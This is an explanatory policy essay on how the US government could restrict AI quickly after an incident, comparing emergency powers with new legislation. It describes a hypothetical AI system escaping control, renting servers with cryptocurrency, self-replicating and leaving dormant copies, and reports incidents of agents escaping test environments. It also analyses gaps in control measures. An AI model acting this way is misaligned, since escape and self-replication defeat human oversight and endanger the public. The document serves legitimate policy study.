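# Emergency powers or legislation: how the United States could restrict AI quickly after an incident

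## The two routes and what each would have to restrict

After a serious AI incident, the President and federal agencies could restrict AI within hours under existing statutes, or Congress could quickly pass a new law. Three bodies of law matter most for the first route. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President regulate or block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency, and it is the legal basis for most American sanctions. Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President prioritise defence contracts, allocate materials and gather information from industry.

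Congress wrote these laws for hostile governments, weapons technology and wartime shortages, not for an AI system that has escaped human control, so the main trade-off is between speed and fit. The government can issue an order the same day, but the order has to fit the existing wording. A new law can fit the problem exactly, but the system keeps running while Congress drafts and votes. Relying on a poorly fitting law has also become riskier since June 2024, when the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright*, told judges to find a statute's best reading themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable one. How much these differences matter depends on what the government would need to stop.

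### An AI system that pays its own way

Suppose an AI system is running outside its operator's control. It rents servers from cloud companies and pays for them in cryptocurrency. It runs on weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download and use, and it copies them to each new server, so switching off one computer does not stop it. For harder problems, it buys answers from stronger models that AI companies host on their own machines.

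*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system much like this and sets out two conditions for its survival. First, over any given period, its expected revenue must at least equal its operating cost, E(R) ≥ C, where C includes model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and money wasted on failed attempts. Second, it must start working copies faster than other people shut them down. If it starts three copies a day and cloud companies shut down two, it gains one a day, and shutting down a third would only hold the number steady. A restriction that covers most of the market can therefore still fail if the remaining sellers allow the system to start copies faster than others shut them down.

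The economic condition is easier to meet than it appears. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model with reported running costs of about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. Those figures come from different systems, so they can't be combined to estimate a profit. But at a dollar an hour, a wallet holding $10,000 would keep one copy running for more than a year with no income. Cutting off what the system's money can buy would therefore work much faster than cutting off its earnings.

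In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods. Agents are further along in copying themselves. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), every model that completed the full sequence of hacking and self-copying was one that the public can obtain. According to the same paper, a rogue frontier system would face extra barriers, since it would first have to smuggle out or recreate its own weights and might then need specialised hardware. Models with downloadable weights don't face the first barrier, so they are a harder case for a government. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent under test found a way to query a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. The company then stopped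 training its most advanced models. The example goes several steps beyond that incident, to a system with its own money and servers.

### Four things to restrict

Shutting down infrastructure is a blunter way to stop an AI system than using the law of commerce. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists the infrastructure that an uncontrolled system would depend on at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. His framework covers incidents in which "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", a definition he takes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Where people can still regain control, he grades the responses by severity. The mildest class includes closer monitoring and isolating particular targets. The most severe includes shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic damage to avoid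 something worse. A government would want to close the four commercial channels that the system in the example uses long before it took such severe measures.

Restricting computing rental is the most direct option. The system cannot run without servers, and every refused rental slows its copying. The government could order cloud companies to drop a particular customer, or to check the identities of all their customers. Identity checks would target a weakness that models had at least recently. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that models could launch cloud servers and write self-spreading programs but struggled with identity verification. Models have improved quickly, so that weakness may not last. Cloud companies outside the United States would also have to cooperate, or the system would move to their servers.

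Payments are harder to stop at the source. Control of a cryptocurrency wallet depends on holding a cryptographic key, and Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level. A restriction would have to apply to the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars and the sellers that accept it. Some sellers of model access and computing already take cryptocurrency directly, so a rule for exchanges alone would miss them.

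Access to hosted models is the easiest channel to close, because the company that runs the model can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. The hard part is identifying the right customer. If the system uses many accounts or goes through resellers, the company may have to choose between letting some of the system's requests through and cutting off every customer.

An order restricting the distribution of model weights can make a website take down a file, which stops new downloads from that site, but it cannot recall the copies already on private machines around the world. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the government may be much less able to respond once a powerful system's weights have been stolen. When a developer has already published a model's weights, a restriction can do more to limit the next model than that one.

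No single agency covers all four channels. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions and would take the lead on payments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, which apply to software and technology. Wasil and colleagues recommended that the government decide in advance which agency does what and write down the triggers for acting.

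How long a restriction lasts also matters. Gruetzemacher warns that a system working against its pursuers might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and that lifting the restrictions before removing those copies would bring back the original problem. Even a restriction imposed within an hour may achieve very little against such a system if it lapses after a month.

### Statutes, orders, rules and letters

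Only a statute can give the government a power it did not have before. Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, and the President must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Most bills never become law, and any bill still pending when a two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced. Those that do pass commonly take months or years, though Congress has moved much faster in a crisis. In August 2026 lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Representative Lieu's official website.

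An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. Government lawyers usually take weeks to draft one, but can do it in hours if they must. It takes effect without a vote, and the next President can revoke it with a signature. An order binds a private company only where the Constitution or a statute already lets the President bind it. For example, an order banning cloud companies from renting servers to unidentified customers could restrict them only as far as the underlying statute allows.

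Agency rules are slower. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires most agencies to use notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, gives the public time to object (30 to 60 days is common), answers the significant objections, and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Drafting and economic analysis take up most of the time, and a major rule often takes more than a year. An agency can skip notice and comment if it shows good cause, such as an emergency in which delay would do harm, but a court may later find that the cause was insufficient. The APA also exempts rules that involve military or foreign affairs, and Congress has separately exempted export controls from notice and comment. This gives the government a reason to present an AI measure as a foreign matter even when most of the servers and victims are in the United States.

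Even after a President orders action under emergency powers, the resulting rule can take years. In January 2021, President Trump used IEEPA to order the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department published its proposed rule three years later, in January 2024. This requirement is close to the check that would hinder the escaped system.

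An order to a single company avoids most of this delay. BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for a stated transaction from that moment on. OFAC can add a person, an entity or an asset to its sanctions list (a "designation"), which freezes the property and bars Americans from dealing with it. Neither step involves a comment period, and the company may get no warning. The closest precedent for AI is an export control order of June 2026, which took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days. The weakness of this method is that it is narrow, so a letter to one cloud company leaves its competitors free to rent to the same customer, at least until they receive their own letters.

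### How a national emergency begins and ends

The President must declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 before using IEEPA. Export controls and the main powers of the DPA need no declaration. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after its committees found that the country had been in a continuous state of emergency for more than 40 years. The Act now covers 117 emergency statutes, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service study.

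The President can declare a national emergency without a vote in Congress. He or she issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress, publishes it in the Federal Register and names the statutes he or she intends to use. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, but individual statutes add conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), for example, requires a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The declaration itself restricts nobody. It allows the President to use powers in those statutes through orders, which are often issued the same day and sometimes in the same document.

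An emergency lapses after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it in the 90 days before the anniversary. The President can also end it at any time. Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that mechanism unconstitutional in another case, and Congress then amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

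Casey and colleagues found that Presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA by 15 January 2024, and that 39 were still in force. Such emergencies often last nearly a decade, and the first, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, was in its fifth decade. Congress had never tried to end one until 2023, and some experts regard the yearly renewal as a formality. This is useful if dormant copies of an AI system remain a danger, because an emergency measure need not expire before the danger does. But how long the measure lasts depends almost entirely on the President, who can end it within a week or keep renewing it for 20 years.

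### The steel seizure and Justice Jackson's three categories

If no statute quite fits and the President acts anyway, the leading precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court case. The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a national strike for 9 April. The evening before, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman relied on no particular statute. His lawyers argued that the President's general constitutional powers, including command of the armed forces, were enough.

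The companies sued at once, and on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. In 1947 Congress had considered letting Presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had rejected the idea. It had instead let them seek a court order delaying a strike for 80 days, an option Truman chose not to use.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on more than the majority's. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress. A President has the most power when acting with Congress's express or implied authorisation, because he has his own powers plus all those Congress can delegate. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President can rely only on his own, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome may depend more on events than on theory.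 A President has the least power when acting against Congress's express or implied will, and courts should be most sceptical of such claims. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category.

A President issuing an emergency order on AI would nearly always cite IEEPA or another statute to place the order in the first category. The lawsuit would then be about whether the statute authorizes the order. If a court said no, the President would be left with the constitutional powers that failed to justify Truman's steel seizure. The 1947 vote adds a complication for anyone drafting AI legislation now. Courts are wary of reading much into failed bills, but if Congress debated a power to shut down AI systems and plainly refused to grant it, a later President who claimed that power could be in a worse position than if Congress had never considered it.

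## The case for acting at once under existing powers

Supporters of executive action argue that a dangerous AI system could do most of its harm while Congress is drafting a law, so the government should use its existing powers. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told an interviewer that the President would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue", as Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, and manages its relations with AI companies. He called export controls an appropriate way to keep those companies in line and said that the executive had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

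Some people outside the government also want the President to take the lead. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government must treat the security of the leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

Defenders of fast action reject the objection that it bypasses Congress, arguing that Congress granted these powers itself. A 2025 commentary, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves*, describes an emergency declaration as activating powers that Congress delegated in advance. On this view, a President who uses IEEPA an hour after an incident is carrying out a decision Congress made in 1977, as long as the statute covers what the order does.

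### What existing law offers

The fullest survey of those statutes is a July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, asked how much of a complete oversight regime the government could build without a new law. By a complete regime they meant tracking and licensing both AI hardware and the creation of frontier models (the most capable ones), and licensing the release of those models. They listed the available powers in order of likely usefulness and estimated how likely the government was to use each. These are the main ones:

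| Power | What it could do | Likelihood of use, as of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, information gathering | Make developers report on their models | Already in use; further use reasonably likely |
| DPA, priorities and allocations | Direct chips and computing to chosen uses | Reasonably likely |
| Export Administration Regulations | Require licences for hardware, software and data | Already in use; further use likely |
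| IEEPA | Block or regulate dealings with foreign interests | Already in use; further use possible |
| Federal funding conditions | Require safety measures of contractors and grantees | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Penalise unfair or deceptive practices | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seize or close electronic devices in an emergency | Unlikely |

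The Defense Production Act came first partly because the government was already using it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety tests. Bullock and colleagues thought officials could in theory go further by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, but they considered this unlikely because no President had used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the Act to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to stop companies from producing something.

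Export controls offer the fastest tool on the list. On 26 August 2022 BIS sent the chip company Nvidia an is-informed letter that immediately imposed a new licence requirement on sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Changing a general rule took longer. BIS restricted advanced chips in October 2022, and Nvidia then modified two of its products to comply. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary at the time, warned that if companies redesigned chips around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day," but the rule covering Nvidia's modified chips came a year after the original.

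The export rules also have a large gap because, as the LawAI memorandum explains, they generally do not apply to software that its owner has published without restrictions. A model whose weights anyone can download, like the one in the escaped-system example, would therefore mostly fall outside them. IEEPA has a similar problem, because it exempts "informational materials" and nobody knows whether courts would count model weights as such. If courts did not, the government could use IEEPA to require American companies to pass a safety evaluation before selling AI subscriptions abroad.

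The powers lower on the list are slower or less certain. A company can escape funding conditions by giving up federal money. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built with illegally collected data, but it works case by case, so LawAI regarded it as a stopgap. Section 606(c) lets the President close or seize devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles, which could arguably cover most servers and data centres. But no President has used it, and Bullock and colleagues doubted that courts would let it support a full programme of AI oversight.

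Bullock and colleagues concluded that "the short answer" to whether existing powers could support a complete regime was "no", and that in the vast majority of cases a President should not create such a large licensing programme without Congress. This weakens the case for emergency action only somewhat, because suspending one model for two weeks takes much less legal authority than licensing a whole industry. A more serious limitation is that the estimates cover only the likelihood of use. Bullock and colleagues declined to estimate whether any measure would survive a lawsuit, since too much would depend on its details.

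LawAI's estimate for export controls has held up well. In 2024, when the government had used the controls mainly against hardware, LawAI wrote that they could "in theory" cover the creation and release of models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two Anthropic models. A month later the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) observed that BIS was using is-informed letters more often and that AI oversight increasingly relied on existing powers instead of AI legislation. Biden's order, by contrast, was rescinded. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration rescinded earlier orders on AI oversight and then, in June 2026, issued its own, which set up the first federal review framework for frontier models.

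### Planning before the emergency

Two advocacy organisations, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, argued more directly for using these powers. In *The White House*, a chapter of their 2024 report, they wrote that agencies "cannot and should not wait" to use existing authority, even if new legislation was also needed. They presented their proposals as options for discussion that needed further legal vetting.

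Their main proposal for the DPA was to use it to gather information. They thought its subpoena power might be the government's best opportunity to look inside certain AI models. They argued that nothing in the Act stopped the Biden administration from demanding information about existing models, although it reportedly planned to apply its reporting rules only to future ones. The President could also make one-off demands for material that the standing rules didn't cover. After an incident, that would let officials ask a developer what its model could do before they decided what to restrict.

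Their proposal on IEEPA was bolder. The statute requires a foreign threat, which is a problem if an American company built the runaway model and runs it in Virginia. The two organisations suggested that the administration explore whether dependence on foreign-made chips could meet that requirement. If it could, the President might block payments connected with the model and freeze foreign assets that contributed to the crisis. But factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so this interpretation would bring nearly every frontier model under a law that Congress limited to foreign threats. A court looking for the statute's best reading would have good reason to reject this interpretation.

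Their most practical idea was to do the legal work before an incident. The National Security Council would write a memorandum describing possible AI emergencies, the criteria for acting and the powers that fitted each case. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel could give its opinion on the responses in advance. They modeled this on the National Response Plan, which the government wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials could then spend the first hours of an incident establishing what had happened instead of searching for a statute that let them act.

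The executive had used such powers by August 2026. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress accepted that the executive might need to act against a dangerous model and that the June restrictions may have been legitimate. But it objected to the administration's secrecy about its decisions and its record of retaliating against opponents, so it asked Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

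### The argument from speed

The general argument for acting at once rests on five claims. Harm from an AI system that copies itself grows by the hour, and agencies already have the staff and legal tools to respond. Companies obey orders before any court rules on them, and courts defer to the executive on factual questions about national security. Officials can also withdraw an order once the danger has passed.

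The harm from a delay depends on how the system spreads. The escaped system described earlier gained one copy a day, so waiting ten days would leave ten more copies to find. If every copy could make another each day, the total would double daily, and a ten-day delay would multiply it by 1,024. Daily doubling could not continue for 30 days, the length of a short public comment period. It would turn each original copy into more than a billion, and the system would run out of money or servers long before then. Acting quickly therefore matters most in the first few days. Wasil and colleagues reached a similar view from a different scenario, in which an AI system rapidly accelerates AI research. They recommended that within 48 hours the government halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring technical and security experts together.

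The location of the copies matters as much as their number. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI system is fairly simple while it remains in data centres and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. A shutdown order could therefore succeed on the first day but fail a month later. Recent incidents make an escape more credible. In August 2026 LawAI (2026) co-hosted a discussion of several containment failures, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This break-in does not show how quickly a system could copy itself, however, and the argument from speed depends on that rate.

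Existing agencies are only partly ready to act. BIS and OFAC already employ lawyers and investigators and can handle classified information, and people who wilfully break sanctions or export control law face up to 20 years in prison. A new AI regulator would have to build all this from nothing. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that BIS needs more resources to enforce its existing controls, and Kharon, a risk analytics company, reported that the Commerce Secretary and the head of BIS had made the same point.

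Checking that hundreds of cloud companies have dropped a customer, or judging whether a warning is true, takes many more people than sending a letter. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up" (CNAS, 2025). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could review models, but the Atlantic Council, in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, described it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. If officials cannot assess a technical claim within hours, they will have to rely on the company they are restricting or on one of its competitors.

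Companies tend to comply with the government before disputing its demands. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down its two models for everyone, although the order covered only foreign persons. Officials blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. Both are large American companies with much to lose in a dispute with the federal government. Small resellers and cloud companies with no American business have much less reason to comply.

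Courts defer to the executive on security threats because it knows more about them than judges, who have neither intelligence agencies nor time to run their own investigations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), for example, the Supreme Court gave weight to the executive's conclusion that supporting even the peaceful activities of terrorist groups would help their violence. Such deference helps the government in disputes over how dangerous a system is. It helps much less in disputes over what a statute permits, which judges have decided for themselves since *Loper Bright*. President Truman lost the steel case even in wartime because the dispute was about his power, not the need for steel.

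Acting fast also means acting when there is the least evidence. Three days after the June order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein judged its legal basis plausible but the facts behind it unclear (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The Atlantic Council article proposed that Congress set a standard of evidence for emergency action against widely used products, modeled on the written findings that sanctions law already requires. That would give a judge something definite to defer to, but it would slow the action somewhat.

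The argument depends heavily on its last step, that officials can undo a mistaken order. Suppose that suspending a model would cost $100 million, and leaving it running would cost $10 billion if it proved dangerous. Suspension would then be worthwhile, on average, whenever the chance of danger exceeded 1 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why supporters would act on weak evidence if the order were short. If it lasted ten times as long and cost ten times as much, the chance of danger would have to exceed 10 percent.

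The June order ended quickly, and the public regained access to Fable 5, one of the two models, on 30 June (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Rasser still calls such orders blunt and points out that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models. Without one, it is hard to say what a company must do to get an order lifted.

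Other emergency measures have lasted much longer. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. A year later he extended it without further explanation, according to Lawfare. It was one of nine national emergencies he declared in his first eight months back. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) argues that he used almost all of them to sideline Congress on policy. TribLive reported that the White House has defended his use of these powers as a way to "quickly rectify" problems that included trade deficits. The United States has run a trade deficit every year since 1976, so a president can appeal to speed even when nothing has suddenly changed.

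An escaped AI system would make it even harder to tell when an emergency was over. If dormant copies might remain, officials acting in good faith could have sound reasons to keep an order in place but be unable to prove they were right. Officials who only wanted to keep their control over AI companies could give the same reasons.

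## The case for acting through Congress

People who want Congress to decide when the government may restrict AI make three main arguments. First, courts will strike down measures that old statutes don't authorise. Second, officials can use a power against companies they dislike if the law sets no standards for its use. Third, a President's order lasts only until that President or a later one revokes it.

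Those who make these arguments want very different laws, so they could all object to the same emergency order and then oppose each other's bills. Rozenshtein, who judged the legal basis of the June order plausible, called on Congress to create a framework for frontier models with "meaningful standards and a defined process". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a stronger system, in which companies would need a licence to train or release a model. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, published under President Biden, asks Congress to shrink the President's powers. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, opposes licensing but calls for a statute with clear standards and civilian control.

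AI companies also have an interest in the outcome. When Anthropic received the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Rozenshtein's LawAI profile, *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein*, now lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, on leave from the University of Minnesota. His June article did not list that position.

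### Legality

The legal argument relies heavily on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would raise a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. They found no agency with the necessary authority. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology can't punish companies that ignore its technical standards. They considered the Defense Production Act too risky a basis and concluded that "Congress must act" if the government wants to regulate what models can do. The new law wouldn't have to list every measure, but it would have to make clear that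 restricting model releases was part of the agency's job.

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) also argues that Biden exceeded his powers under the Defense Production Act. She would let the President use the Act for AI only if an order had a concrete link to national defence, answered a specific threat and served a tangible defence need. But she doesn't propose a new AI regulator. She expects that Congress would give any regulator broad powers because its members know little about AI, and that the regulator would then depend on the largest companies for expertise. Those companies could help write rules that start-ups couldn't afford to follow. Her argument therefore supports limiting the President, but only partly supports legislation.

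Both papers are mainly about lasting regulation, so their arguments are weaker against a short emergency order. Mark and Scher accept that emergency powers might be enough to restrict dangerous AI "in a true emergency". Mehra's demand for a specific threat is also easier to meet once an AI system has escaped and officials can name the servers it is using. She adds that courts defer more to a President acting against a foreign threat, as the Supreme Court did in 2018 when it upheld President Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries. That ruling would be a weak precedent for restricting a runaway system built and hosted in the United States.

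An order can achieve its purpose before a judge rules on it. Biden's AI order stood for almost 15 months, and Mark and Scher note that nobody had challenged it in court by the day Trump rescinded it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis of the June order "novel and uncertain". One company sued over that order on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. The legal objection to an order is therefore much stronger when the restriction has to last for months, as it might if an escaped system left dormant copies.

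A new statute could give the government authority to restrict AI, but the restrictions would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of language models is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms behind AI models and the text that people use models to write, but probably not model weights. They think a licensing system for model releases would probably survive, partly because it can give companies procedural safeguards. A law that classified AI research as secret would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

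### Waiting for a deadlocked Congress

The main reply to the argument from legality is that Congress may not provide the missing authority when the government needs it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September 2026, after AI companies had given dire warnings about their own models, no AI safety bill had enough support to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, didn't expect any AI measure to get a vote in that work period. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart President, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not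 even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

Congress has since become more active. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Only one had a Republican sponsor. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but supporters will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills then. They would also need many Republican votes to override a veto by Trump.

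Mehra's figures suggest that restrictive bills are particularly unlikely to pass. By January 2025, members of Congress had introduced more than 120 bills on AI, but Congress had passed only a handful. Most of those were parts of larger packages, and they promoted AI research instead of restraining it. Mehra accepted that this record might push Presidents towards executive action as a faster workaround.

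Passing a law may not restrict AI quickly either if an agency then has to write the rules. Mark and Scher describe two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, one before the public comment period and one after it. With 60 days for comments, the process could take 240 days, plus the time needed to draft the rule and answer comments. At one copy a day, the escaped system in the earlier example would have 240 more copies by then. Congress could avoid much of this delay if the law exempted urgent AI rules from White House review and public comment.

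A serious incident might break the deadlock, though it would also make careful drafting harder. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, warn that a White House without an orderly process would improvise under intense political pressure and probably go too far. They see the choice as between considered rules now and panicked rules later. Their warning is a good reason to legislate before an incident, but it offers little help to officials who face one before Congress has passed anything.

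### Abuse

Even a lawful power can be dangerous if officials don't have to explain how they use it. Rozenshtein called the June order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts. The administration said Anthropic had refused to fix a serious weakness in its safeguards. Anthropic replied that a tester had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the occasion to celebrate the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. None of this proves retaliation, but without a published standard, outsiders couldn't check whether the government was treating Anthropic like its competitors.

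Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, bases the same objection on three principles from legal theory: people should be able to know the rules in advance, officials should act only where they have clear authority, and the government should treat like cases alike. He argues that, under the last principle, other companies with similar models should also have received letters. The Center for American Progress worried about favouritism as well as punishment. A secret approval process could give one political party early access to the best models before an election, or hold back a company if the President's family had invested in its competitor. These cases are hypothetical, but nobody outside the government could easily rule them out under the current process.

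The National Taxpayers Union warned that President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act could lead to "backdoor licensing", with later administrations restricting AI models to suit their ideology. It asked Congress to define the permitted uses more narrowly, approve any new interpretation of the Act, and put an expiry date on uses outside core national defence. Its argument that AI had little proven connection to national defence has weakened, since Anthropic's models were running on classified military networks by February 2026. But its concern about ideology doesn't depend on that argument, and applies equally to presidents of either party.

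Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so each renewal is a chance to make such changes. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would postpone the expiry date of 30 September 2026 by five years and amend the Act at the same time.

Statutes can be misused too, even when Congress has written limits into them. Congress passed two laws on supply-chain risks to stop hostile actors from sabotaging government technology. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The only previous order under one of the laws was against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, according to *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein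 2026). The Pentagon carried out its threat, and on 26 March a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026). HSF Kramer reported in November that a California court had found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while a federal appeals court had upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The statutory limits gave Anthropic grounds to challenge the designations in court but didn't prevent them.

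A purpose-built licensing law could have the same weakness. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted that an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration would punish politically disfavoured companies and come under the influence of the industry. But it thought the White House's informal process was in some ways worse, because a regulator created by Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. This is a fairly modest argument for legislation, since officials could still act from bad motives.

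Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, suggests giving companies written notice, time to fix the problem and a route of appeal. Before restricting an American model, the government would have to show that open or foreign models didn't already offer the same dangerous capability. Unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe, officials would try narrower measures before a full shutdown. The June dispute ended with a narrower measure when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to only about 100 vetted American institutions. A waiting period would make little sense for a system that was already copying itself, so any such law would need an exception for urgent cases, which officials inclined to abuse the power would have good reason to use.

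Maldonado also points out that the administration could adopt rules like these itself. That would answer much of the objection about standards without waiting for Congress, but the President could also withdraw the rules.

### Durability

American AI policy has changed direction quickly even within one presidency. In May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning and helped derail the order. On 2 June Trump signed an order with the same title, which stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic.

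A new President can undo a whole policy. After rescinding Biden's AI order, Trump withdrew a Biden rule that had placed export controls on model weights. Rozenshtein argued in February that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of President. He was writing about military uses of AI, but the point applies equally to emergency restrictions. Some supporters of light regulation also want permanence. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, in its *Written Submission for the Record* (2026), urged Congress to give federal AI work, including model evaluations, a lasting basis in law, because much of it depended on coordination within the executive branch.

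Some executive measures last for years, such as the emergencies under IEEPA. An order tends to last when successive Presidents agree with it or would lose political support by ending it. Successive Presidents have not agreed on AI restrictions so far.

A statute also depends on the President, who can decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the law against TikTok. Courts rarely order the executive to enforce a law against a private company. This risk is greatest when a statute allows an official to act but doesn't require it. Under the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the December proposals, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The President can fire the Secretary, so a President who thought the danger was a hoax could prevent the Secretary from using this power.

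A statute's permanence is a drawback when the technology changes quickly. Mark and Scher warn that sensible measures of a model's capability and safety can change within months, while a statute may stand for decades. Thresholds fixed by Congress will soon be out of date, but letting an agency revise them hands back some of the discretion that worries Mehra and the National Taxpayers Union. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the law, but a deadlocked Congress might let a useful restriction lapse.

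Congress can make a law less dependent on the President by letting other people enforce it. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If victims could sue under that provision, developers would have a reason to contain their systems even under an administration that ignored the rest of the law. But victims would sue after the harm, and a lawsuit can't make a cloud company shut down an escaped system that same day.

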